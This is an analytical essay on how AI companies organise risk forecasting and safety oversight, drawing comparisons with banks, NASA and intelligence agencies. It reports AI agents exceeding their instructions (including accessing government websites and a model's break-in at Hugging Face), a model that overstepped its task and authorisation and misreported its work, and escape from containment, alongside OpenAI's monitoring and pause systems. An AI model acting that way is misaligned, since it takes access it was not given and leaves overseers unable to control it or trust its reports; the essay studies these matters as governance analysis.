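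OpenAI could answer that it had specified the missing safeguards by then, or soon afterwards. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, described much stricter isolation of Astra from the internet and other systems. It didn't present these controls as the missing Critical standard, and an outsider can't tell whether the SAG had accepted them as that standard. Neither August post mentions the SAG or the SSC.

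The decisions of that summer had several causes. OpenAI named two, the July attack on Hugging Face and, separately, the evidence about Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the company stressed that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the attack. The dates support this for only some of the measures.

| Measure | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| Planning for High-level hacking ability, December 2025 | A forecast |
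| Pause on research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, July 2026 | The Hugging Face incident |
| Monitoring of all use of Astra with tools, 7 August | Tests of Astra |
| Two-week pause in some training, with the largest planned run on hold | Both the incident and the tests, by OpenAI's account |
| Stronger safeguards required before Astra's release, 1 September | Further tests and the Critical finding |

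Long-range analysis had supplied the definition of Critical. Without it, the August results would have been high scores with no agreed meaning. The analysis probably helped with the release as well. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the launch of Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning and two days after the Critical finding. The company could hardly have designed and built all the necessary defences in that time, so it must have relied partly on work begun when it was preparing for High models. It also restricted access to Astra's strongest hacking abilities, which Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted would prevent some legitimate defensive work too.

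Forecasting did worse on timing. OpenAI learned from recent tests, rather than a forecast, that Astra might be Critical, and the rules for that level were still unfinished. The gap between High and Critical was short, so the lead-time calculation would have supported an early start.

A wrong forecast had also affected the safeguards directly. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, which is sensible if its estimates are right. When an estimate is too low, staff don't collect the evidence that would have shown them their mistake.

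The new monitoring system depends less on such estimates. OpenAI now requires it for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, during all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations that involve tools. OpenAI says the system uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the models it monitors. Constantin overstated this by describing it as a fifth of the machine, because the figure doesn't apply to all of OpenAI's computing.

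When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They must therefore pause even if they are unsure, whereas an unfinished SAG review doesn't stop a launch. This difference makes some sense, because pausing one experiment is much less disruptive than delaying a product. But it gives staff more power to act on an alarm about what a model is doing now than on a forecast of what the next model will do.

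### GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026

Late in September OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an updated version of the model it had launched that month. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the update "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of its task and its authorisation, or for how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. She said that a model that gives up at the first obstacle is not much use, but one that persists may bypass a restriction its user wanted it to respect. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at persisting.

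Beaumont reported in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that the concerns came from OpenAI's own researchers, so the direct cause was late testing of a nearly finished model. But incidents had made the company stricter about alignment, and a model with the same faults might have passed a few months earlier. The week before the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites.

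Long-range analysts had anticipated this type of problem. The 2025 framework listed reliable obedience to instructions as one of the arguments a Safeguards Report could make about a dangerous model, and gave attempts to escape a container as evidence against such obedience. It also listed long-range autonomy as a subject for research, but set no threshold for autonomy. The loss-of-control tiers in the *Frontier Governance Framework* do take a model's autonomy into account, though OpenAI described them as exploratory except where they concern AI self-improvement. The analysts may have prepared their colleagues to take the test results seriously, but the public accounts of the decision don't mention a forecast that this model would overstep its authority.

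It is also unclear who made the decision. Appendix B assigns it to the chief executive or his designee. Jain explained it publicly, but neither CBS News nor Beaumont reported whether she had made it, whether the SAG had recommended it, or whether anyone on the product side had objected. If she had the authority to withhold the model herself, the merged safety organisation has more power over releases than its formal role implies. If Sam Altman overruled a request to launch, withholding the model depended on him, and he could decide differently about the next one.

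Withholding this model was probably easier than withholding its predecessor would have been. Customers could already use GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI was giving up an improvement rather than its main product. Executives across the industry were calling for a slower pace, and several were due to meet President Trump in Washington the next day. Acting on a warning about a flagship model would be harder if the model had passed its tests and a rival was about to launch. OpenAI hasn't publicly faced that choice, and its written rules would let the chief executive make it without waiting for the SAG.

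## Pay, computing power, job security and freedom to publish

An executive who dislikes the risk analysts' findings can put pressure on them without changing their place on the organisation chart. He can turn down their request for computing power, hold back their next paper, or dismiss one of them, which the others will notice. Pay can influence them without anyone intervening, because an analyst who owns shares loses money if her warning lowers the share price.

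### Computing power

Analysts need computing power to test unfinished models and to repeat experiments often enough to trust the results. Suppose an analyst wants to measure how often a model succeeds at a hacking task, and the true rate is about 50 percent. With 400 attempts, her margin of error is about 5 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. With 25 attempts, it is about 20 points. If an executive grants her only a sixteenth of the computing power she asked for, she can still run the study, but her report will probably be too imprecise to justify a delay.

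Researchers at OpenAI apply to top executives for computing credits, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). People close to the company said that those who didn't work on language models often got nothing, or too little to validate their research. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, disputed this and said that long-term research still used most of OpenAI's computing power. Risk analysts mostly study language models, so they may get more computing power than the neglected groups, which included the team behind the video generator Sora. But they depend for it on the same executives as the teams whose models they assess.

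A published pledge could protect analysts from this kind of refusal, but OpenAI reportedly did not keep the one it made. In July 2023 it promised the Superalignment team "20% of the compute we've secured to date", over four years. When Jan Leike resigned in May 2024, he complained that his team had been "struggling for compute", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Later that month Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that the team's allocation never came close to 20 percent.

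Nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. According to Fortune, it could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or very little at first and most of it in the final year. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI hadn't yet broken its promise when it closed the team after ten months, but the researchers would have had little computing power for experiments in 2024 because most of it wasn't due until 2027.

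The words "secured to date" also tied the pledge to the company's size in 2023. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, wrote in January 2026 that the company's computing capacity, measured by electricity use, had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025. The last column below assumes the team always had sole use of a fifth of the 2023 capacity.

| Year | OpenAI's capacity | The pledge as a share of it |
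|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 20% |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 7% |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 2% |

OpenAI could therefore have kept the most generous version of its promise in 2025 with about 2 percent of its computers. The team needed the chips earlier, when they were scarcer, which may explain some of the refusals. A research team that wants a pledge to last should ask for a share of current capacity and a delivery date for each part.

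In September 2026, Chen told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI had moved 5 to 10 percent of its computing resources from training new models to safety work, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic and OpenAI Redirect Resources to AI Safety Amid Revenue Losses*. This is a smaller share than the 20 percent promised to Superalignment, but probably more computing power. Even at OpenAI's 2025 capacity, it would be 0.1 to 0.2 gigawatts, two to five times the promised fifth of 2023 capacity.

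However, the two figures cover different work. The 2023 pledge was to one research team, while "safety work" can include monitoring models as they run, which uses a lot of computing power. Chen's figure could therefore be accurate even if the forecasters received no computing power.

### Anthropic's delay and the staff it moved

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described what the company was doing voluntarily in the meantime. Anthropic had moved the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already transferred dozens of technical employees to safety projects and was now transferring more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders.

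Amodei said no security or safety incident had prompted the delay. OpenAI's comparable pauses that summer and autumn followed incidents or alarming test results, so Anthropic's decision is better evidence that a company can slow down before a problem appears. Amodei also said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

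The first group came mainly from the teams that train models and run them for customers. They know how the systems work, so they are more useful than the same number of new recruits. Moving them also slows the work they leave. But their new projects are in alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. The announcement didn't include forecasting, although the hundred newly reassigned people number more than three times the Anthropic Institute's staff at its launch.

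Two of the changes could help long-horizon analysts anyway. Anthropic says that before it uses significant new algorithms in training, it is assessing how they would affect safety and how easily people could monitor the resulting models. This assessment is partly a forecast because it happens before training. The company will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop its successors, which gives human researchers more time to study it.

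Amodei described these measures as first steps that Anthropic hopes to formalise. Until it does, the same executives can send the staff back to their old teams as easily as they moved them. Outsiders would find this hard to detect because they can't see who is working on what. Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei arguing that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

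### Shares and the approach of a sale

AI companies pay many of their employees partly in shares, and this affects risk analysts whether or not they work in the product teams. An analyst might have a salary of $300,000 and shares worth $3 million. If she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that her report will delay the company's main product, and that a delay would lower the share price by 20 percent, then sending the report would cost her an average of 0.1 × 0.2 × $3 million = $60,000, a fifth of her salary.

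Shares can also encourage caution. If a disaster would halve the share price and her report makes it 4 percentage points less likely, she gains an average of 0.04 × 0.5 × $3 million, which is also $60,000. Her financial interests then balance, unless most of the damage would fall on people outside the company or come after she has sold her shares.

The second condition is a particular problem for long-horizon analysis. Before a company goes public, its staff may have few chances to sell their shares, and afterwards it usually bars them from selling for several months, so their wealth depends heavily on the share price when they can first sell. An analyst who expects to sell next summer and is studying a danger expected in 2029 would lose money if her warning caused a delay now, but would no longer hold shares when the disaster happened. Even if she stays honest, her colleagues and managers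 have the same incentive to doubt her.

Anthropic completed a record $81 billion offering and began trading on 19 November. Its valuation reached $2 trillion on the first day and later settled at around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. An employee's holding worth $3 million at the higher valuation would be worth about $1.95 million at the lower one, a change few employees earn enough in salary to ignore.

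Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the training delay, which would have added $477,000 to a $3 million holding. One day's trading can't show that investors rewarded caution, since they may have been reacting to other news, but it does suggest that analysts shouldn't assume every delay will make them poorer. However, Anthropic was postponing a model that investors had not yet seen, and delaying a product with waiting customers could affect the share price differently.

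Executives usually have more at stake than analysts. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argued that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned, and observed that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share offering. In a later essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic has often given up revenue or some of its lead over competitors for its mission, which partly answers Karpf. The training delay is an example, but the offering went ahead on time.

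Companies can also use shares to discourage criticism from people who leave. Daniel Kokotajlo said in 2024 that he had given up his equity in OpenAI so that he could criticise the company. Vox then reported that, under OpenAI's exit documents, departing staff could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to disparage the company. After the report, OpenAI said that it had never taken back anyone's earned shares and wouldn't do so, which Kokotajlo couldn't have known when he resigned. It also released most former staff from the promise.

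Some employees have chosen to give up their financial stake. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about the dangers of AI, has pledged to donate his equity, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. This makes it harder to accuse him of speaking for money. But a company can't depend on such pledges, because they are easier for people who are already wealthy or unusually committed, and they typically come after the person has left.

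### Freedom to publish

Publication lets outsiders check analysts' work and helps the analysts find other jobs. It also gives them a reputation that doesn't depend on their employer. Analysts without that reputation are easier to ignore and have more to lose by resigning.

WIRED reported in December 2025, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the harm AI could do to the economy. Tom Cunningham, an economist at the company, had left in September. In a parting message to colleagues, he described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for OpenAI. WIRED's sources said the company's greater caution about publishing had contributed to at least one other departure from the economics team.

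Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in an internal memo that the company should still talk about hard subjects. But he argued that because OpenAI was releasing AI as well as studying it, the company should build solutions and not only raise problems. A spokesman said OpenAI had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, and that the team studied both the benefits of AI and the disruption it might cause.

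Kwon's argument is reasonable advice about what a company should do after it finds a problem, but it is a poor test for deciding what to publish. If analysts had to wait for a solution, they would publish their most worrying long-range findings last. A study of how many jobs AI could replace by 2030 is useful even if nobody at OpenAI knows how to help the people who would lose them, and governments may need the study to start looking for an answer.

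The evidence of suppression is incomplete. WIRED relied mostly on anonymous sources. The Irish Times later listed Cunningham among staff who had left over the shift of resources towards ChatGPT, a somewhat different complaint, though he may have had both reasons. To settle the matter, someone would have to compare the papers that OpenAI's economists proposed with those the company allowed them to release. Even that would miss studies they never proposed because they expected a refusal.

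People studying AGI made similar complaints about publication, including Miles Brundage when he left in 2024. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on research into AGI risks that year and said communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence over what the company considered appropriate to publish, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*. The complaints came from different teams, so a quarrel between one economist and one manager is unlikely to explain them all.

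When Anthropic launched its Institute in March 2026, it promised to report "candidly" on what it was learning from building AI. Analysts who leave one company can sometimes continue their work at another, as Zoë Hitzig did when she moved to the Institute from OpenAI, where she had studied AI's social and economic effects. But Anthropic didn't say in the launch announcement who could stop the Institute from publishing a finding, or whether its staff could appeal.

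That question has mattered more since Anthropic went public. If the Institute concluded that the next model would need six months of extra safeguards, the news could move the share price. Lawyers would have good reason to review the finding before publication, and their review could delay it even if nobody wanted to hide anything. One test of Anthropic's promise will be whether the Institute publishes findings that embarrass the company early enough to affect a decision.

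### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on AI safety and alignment teams. Two of them had helped investigate the July attack on Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which examined the company's internal records of the attack.

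Korbak wrote on X on 8 October that OpenAI's head of safety had called him into a meeting and said the company no longer trusted him. The only reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR, which he said was his job. Nobody gave him details or put anything in writing. Korbak believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026).

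Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and had implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denied. He was working across companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. The three wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

OpenAI said an investigation found that all three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It didn't specify what information was involved. OpenAI also said it agreed with the recommendations in their letter, which urged it to keep working with outside researchers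 and to preserve people's ability to monitor models.

An AI company has to protect some information even from friendly outsiders. A description of a weakness in its monitoring, for example, could help an attacker or a competitor. So OpenAI may have dismissed three people who broke a legitimate rule, but its managers may also have tolerated similar conduct from people who criticised them less. To judge the dismissals, an outsider would need to see the written policy, the material the researchers shared and how the company treated other employees who shared similar things, none of which is public.

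Whichever account is right, the dismissals can affect the people who remain. If a company explains that it dismissed someone for sending a particular file to an outsider, colleagues can avoid doing the same. If it says only that it has lost trust in someone whose job was to talk to outsiders, cautious colleagues will talk to outsiders less about everything. OpenAI may have withheld the details for legal reasons or to protect the three people's privacy, but its silence makes this effect worse. Zvi also warned that the dismissals could discourage staff from sharing information with the outside assessors OpenAI signed up in November.

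In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks. It wasn't clear at the time what they had supposedly leaked, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner had been on the Superalignment team. He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had shared a document about future safety and security measures with three outside researchers, after removing anything he considered sensitive. He said OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

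OpenAI denied that it had dismissed Aschenbrenner for raising safety concerns. If his account is accurate, the line OpenAI objected to was part of a long-range forecast. A forecast of when AGI will arrive can reveal a company's plans to its competitors, so forecasters may find it harder than testers to discuss their work with outsiders without breaching confidentiality.

### What Californian law protects

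In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter about the lack of protection for whistleblowers in the AI industry. According to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*, they argued that companies had strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight and that specially designed governance structures wouldn't be enough to change this. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some of these employees a remedy.

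The law covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer of advanced AI may not punish them for reporting a problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix it. The employee must reasonably believe either that the company has broken the law's rules on advanced AI or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, such as a single incident that could kill more than 50 people.

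An employee who sues must first show that a protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. The largest developers must also let covered staff report dangers anonymously and send monthly updates to those who do. They must pass the reports to their officers and directors at least every quarter, so a warning can reach the board even if the directors don't ask for it.

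The dismissals at OpenAI show how narrow these protections are. Korbak's internal warnings about monitoring might be protected if he reasonably believed that the danger was specific and substantial. His conversations with METR staff, which he says OpenAI gave as the reason for his dismissal, would be harder to defend because METR is not among the recipients the law lists. In a lawsuit, the two sides would probably argue over whether the warnings or the conversations led to his dismissal.

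Long-range forecasters may have even less protection. An analyst who finds that a current model can help make a weapon can identify a specific danger, but one who estimates a 20 percent chance that a model in 2028 will escape human control may struggle to show that the company's present activities are dangerous. The forecaster has a better claim if the company has broken a written rule, such as a commitment in its published safety framework. A framework that requires regular forecasts would therefore give analysts a stronger legal position than one that only encourages planning ahead.

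SB 53 also doesn't protect an employee who goes to the press. A lawsuit can take years, and though it can compensate an analyst for losing her job, it can't make executives give her computing power or approve her papers.

### Interviews with staff inside product organisations

Most people who lose such arguments never post about them, so interviews are a useful check on the stories of those who leave publicly. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, Rakova and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations who worked on making AI fairer and more accountable. They found that companies commonly acted only after outside pressure, such as bad press, and that staff often did this work on top of their official jobs and got little credit for it in performance reviews.

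For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin, Smart and colleagues (2023) interviewed about 25 technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. The workers struggled to get attention in organisations built around product launches and to express ethical problems in the numbers their companies used to set goals. This matches Holmstrom and Milgrom's prediction about tasks that are hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations also made the workers lose knowledge and relationships they depended on.

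Because the companies gave them little formal support, these workers took a personal risk whenever they raised a problem. Ali and colleagues found that the risk was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds. A company can have a good ethics policy and a dedicated team, and still leave each member to decide whether an objection is worth the risk to their career.

Widder, Zhen, Dabbish and colleagues (2023) reported similar limits among software engineers in *It's About Power*, based on a survey of 115 people and interviews with 21. Many could identify an ethical problem but lacked the power to resolve it. Personal circumstances, such as a visa that depended on their job, held some of them back. Two analysts with the same manager and contract can therefore differ greatly in how freely they speak if losing the job would harm one much more than the other.

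Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 practitioners about what makes companies take responsible AI work more seriously. In *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, they report varied, sometimes conflicting motives and no method that was sure to work.

These studies describe past conditions, which may differ from those at AI companies in 2026. Most of the people interviewed worked on problems in existing products, such as unfair treatment or loss of privacy, and few if any forecast catastrophic risks. People who agree to such interviews may also be unusually frustrated. None of the four studies compared embedded teams with similar teams outside product development, so they can't show that moving the staff would have helped. A separate team would have avoided some of the pressure of launches, but its members could still have depended on the company for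 their visas, performance reviews and jobs.

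## What banks, spaceflight, intelligence agencies and corporate foresight units show

Strong and weak risk departments are much easier to compare in banking than in AI, because large banks must disclose a good deal about their senior staff and their losses. NASA and the intelligence agencies offer fewer cases, but official inquiries have examined their records in detail. Corporate foresight units do the work most like long-horizon risk analysis, but the evidence on whether that work helps is the weakest of the four.

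### Banks: rank, pay and reporting line

A bank's risk department estimates how much the bank could lose and sets limits for its traders and lenders. Many banks put a chief risk officer in charge, a senior executive responsible for risk across the company who runs no business line. Banks often call this department the second of three lines of defence, between the staff who take risks and the auditors. Some people have proposed the same model for AI companies.

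*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) covers 72 listed American banking groups from 1995 to 2010, which together held 78 percent of the banking system's assets in 2007. The paper gives each bank a yearly score based on six facts. Four concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the bank's five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two are whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance, and whether the committee met more often than average.

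Ellul and Yerramilli's main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year. For the average bank, this was 4.7 percent. When a bank's score was one standard deviation higher, its tail risk the following year was 5.4 to 13.2 percent lower, depending on the statistical model. For the average bank, that means a fall of 4.1 to 4.4 percent on those days instead of 4.7. The effect is modest, but it was largest when they compared each bank with itself over time, which rules out explanations based on permanent differences between banks. Banks with high scores before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and better profits in 2007 and 2008.

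A cautious bank might both hire a powerful risk officer and take fewer risks, without the officer causing the caution. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this. Banks that did badly in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk departments in the following years, and didn't strengthen them more than other banks did. Bushman, Davidson, Dey and colleagues (2016), in *Bank CEO Materialism, Corporate Culture and Risk*, found that risk departments scored lower at banks with materialistic chief executives. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests and concluded that changing attitudes to risk couldn't explain the whole result, but they admitted that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

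In a draft, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) reported that banks with strong risk departments held fewer risky mortgage securities and traded fewer derivatives during the crisis. Both results lost statistical significance in the later version, once they accounted for the very largest banks behaving differently.

This study mainly tests the risk officer's pay and rank. A risk officer among the five best-paid people in a bank is separate from the business lines but very close to the top, so the result supports giving risk officers influence as much as it supports separating them from the business. Ellul and Yerramilli found similar results when they added to the score whether the risk officer reported to the board, but a combined score can't show how much the reporting line contributed.

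*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) tested whether banks' share returns differed according to whom the chief risk officer reported to. It covered 372 American banks but had full details of risk management for only 85, most of them large. In 2006, the chief risk officer reported to the board at seven of these banks and to the chief executive at six. The 85 banks lost an average of 26 percent of their share value between July 2007 and December 2008. After adjusting for size, capital and other factors, and compared with the remaining banks, returns were about 24 percentage points higher where the risk officer reported to the board and about 28 points lower where the officer reported to the chief executive.

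These differences are very large, but they depend on 13 banks. The model had 16 explanatory variables, so different results at one or two banks could have changed the findings substantially. Aebi and colleagues also said they had no valid statistical instrument for ruling out hidden causes. For example, a cautious board might both insist on hearing from the risk officer and discourage reckless lending.

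Giving the risk officer a seat on the bank's executive board had no clear relation to its returns. Having a risk committee was associated with returns about 31 points lower, before accounting for how often it met, and each meeting during the year was associated with returns about 5 points higher. By this estimate, banks with a committee did as well as banks without one only if the committee met at least six or seven times a year. Banks in trouble may have set up committees that did little, or the busier committees may have helped, but the study doesn't show which.

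Aebi and colleagues warned that a more independent risk officer might make a bank less profitable in normal times. An AI company could have the same problem, because a risk officer who delays launches costs it money every year, while the benefit may come only in the year of a disaster.

### A risk officer without power, or with the wrong aims

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American banking reform after the crisis, required banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board. Banks with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer who reported to both the chief executive and the committee. Some banks already met these requirements and others had to change, which allowed a better test of cause and effect.

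*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared the two groups using data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. Risk fell after the law passed, but it fell no more at the banks that had to create a committee than at the others. There was weak evidence that adding a chief risk officer increased risk. The paper also compared banks just above and below the size limits, but Balasubramanyan and colleagues (2023) explained that too few banks were near the $50 billion limit to test the effect of risk officers this way.

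The result is compatible with Ellul and Yerramilli's because the studies measured different things. Dodd-Frank made banks create the post of chief risk officer, whereas Ellul and Yerramilli measured how senior and well paid its holder was. They also defined the post more broadly, counting chief credit officers with bank-wide duties. A bank can obey the law by appointing someone and then ignore that person, so a similar law for AI companies could give every company a chief risk officer without changing any releases.

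Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, argued that risk officers can make matters worse. They studied American banks' use of new and complex derivatives, contracts whose value depends on other assets such as mortgages, from 1995 to 2010. Their sample was the 157 largest banks, according to Ncontracts' *3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail* (2017). Banks that appointed a chief risk officer went on to use more of these derivatives.

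They proposed two explanations. One was that risk experts gained influence by promising to raise profits. A University of Toronto article quotes Pernell saying that risk managers started promoting riskier behaviour "in the name of 'maximizing risk-adjusted returns'". The other was moral licensing, the tendency of people who have done something responsible to feel freer to act less responsibly afterwards. In this explanation, once a bank had a senior risk officer, its other managers assumed that the officer was dealing with risk and became less careful about their own trades.

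Banks may instead have hired risk officers because they already planned to trade more derivatives. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives operations had stronger risk departments, which fits this explanation. A good risk officer could also allow a bank to hold more derivatives while reducing its losses on the worst days, so both studies could be right.

Even so, both explanations are plausible in an AI company. A head of risk who earns her colleagues' respect by finding ways to launch dangerous models safely may come to see every danger as solvable with safeguards. A separate risk team may also lead researchers to stop looking for problems themselves, which was part of OpenAI's case for merging its safety teams into research. The bank evidence partly supports this argument, although Pernell and her colleagues observed the growth in derivatives, not what managers were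 thinking.

None of these studies examines forecasting on its own. Mikes found that some banks' risk departments concentrated on measuring risk, while others, more sceptical of numbers, gave top managers alternative scenarios and expert opinions on emerging dangers. In *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, she distinguished departments that wanted an influential expert voice in key decisions from those that wanted formal links between risk and performance measurement. A long-horizon team at an AI company would probably resemble the departments that produced scenarios, but the large statistical studies don't report results for those departments separately.

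### NASA after the loss of Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 as it returned to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing during launch and made a hole that let in hot gas. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blamed NASA's organisation as much as the foam. According to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* (2003), the board found that politics, budgets, schedule pressure and managers' complacency all contributed.

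Much of the schedule pressure came from NASA's plan to launch a section of the International Space Station on 19 February 2004. NASA had agreed the date with Congress in 2001 to ease concerns about the station, which was late and over budget, according to SlashGear's *The Columbia Disaster*. Managers received a computer screensaver that counted down to the launch. When foam came off another shuttle, Atlantis, in October 2002, managers kept the shuttles flying and let the deadline for explaining the foam loss slip past the next launches.

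After foam hit the shuttle Columbia, engineers tried to get pictures of its wing in orbit. Investigators counted three requests, all of which failed. Senior managers treated the strike mainly as a maintenance problem that might delay later flights. Engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have required proof that it was safe. NASA's safety staff were supposed to provide an independent check, but they depended on the shuttle programme for money and said little at the important meetings.

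The Columbia case is therefore evidence about who controls budgets and decisions more than about physical or organisational distance. The safety staff had their own office and title, but the shuttle programme paid for their work and decided which requirements it could waive. According to Warwick, Stephen Turcotte, a member of the investigation board, said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

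In its executive summary, which Spaceflight Now published, the board recommended an independent technical authority with "complete control over specifications and requirements, and waivers to them". NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies, analyse trends across flights and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. The power to classify anomalies would have mattered in October 2002, when the shuttle programme itself decided how serious the foam loss was.

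NASA carried out much of this plan but changed its structure. In 2003 it set up an engineering and safety centre in Virginia that could investigate problems without programme funding. By early 2005 it had made its chief engineer the technical authority, and he delegated his powers to named specialists. The following year, under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, NASA moved much of this authority to the engineering departments of its field centres. These departments remained outside the programmes' chain of command, and an engineer who disagreed with a programme manager could appeal as far as the administrator.

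The new system had an early test in June 2006. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might still come off part of the fuel tank. Griffin overruled them. He argued partly that a delay would crowd later flights into the years before the shuttle's planned retirement and increase schedule pressure. Scolese and O'Connor didn't appeal, because the astronauts could wait aboard the space station for rescue if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely in July.

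Independence had worked in that two senior officials recorded a clear objection and kept their jobs. But they had no veto, and the schedule was again an argument for launching. An AI company's chief executive could make nearly the same argument as Griffin, that a delay now would force a more hurried launch later.

The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without another loss, but this is weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, a rate of about 1.8 percent. At that rate, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row is about 67 percent (0.982²²). NASA also made physical changes to the fuel tank and began inspecting the heat shield in orbit, which may have reduced the risk more than the new reporting lines did.

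### Intelligence: how close analysts should be to policymakers

Intelligence analysts forecast what foreign governments will do, often from poor evidence, for officials who already favour a policy. The classic account of their position is *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* (1949) by Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who later ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates. Kent wanted analysts close enough to policymakers to know what they needed, but not so close that they lost their objectivity. He thought analysts should inform policy and leave the choice of policy to others, so his name later became associated with keeping analysts further from policymakers.

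Robert Gates, who took charge of the CIA's analysis in 1982, thought the agency had become too isolated from the officials it served. He wanted analysts to learn which decisions officials faced and to answer the questions they were asking. When President George H. W. Bush nominated him to lead the CIA in 1991, several former colleagues told the Senate that he had slanted reports on the Soviet Union to suit his superiors. Gates denied it, and the Senate confirmed him by 64 votes to 31.

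Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, compared the two approaches in *Enemies of Intelligence* (2007). He leaned towards Gates's model because he thought that analysis nobody uses has little value, however objective it is. His earlier paper, *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), argued that in the best-known intelligence failures, the officials who received the warnings usually made the worst mistakes, and analysts only occasionally did. On this view, moving analysts further from officials would protect the analysis, which fails less often than officials' use of it.

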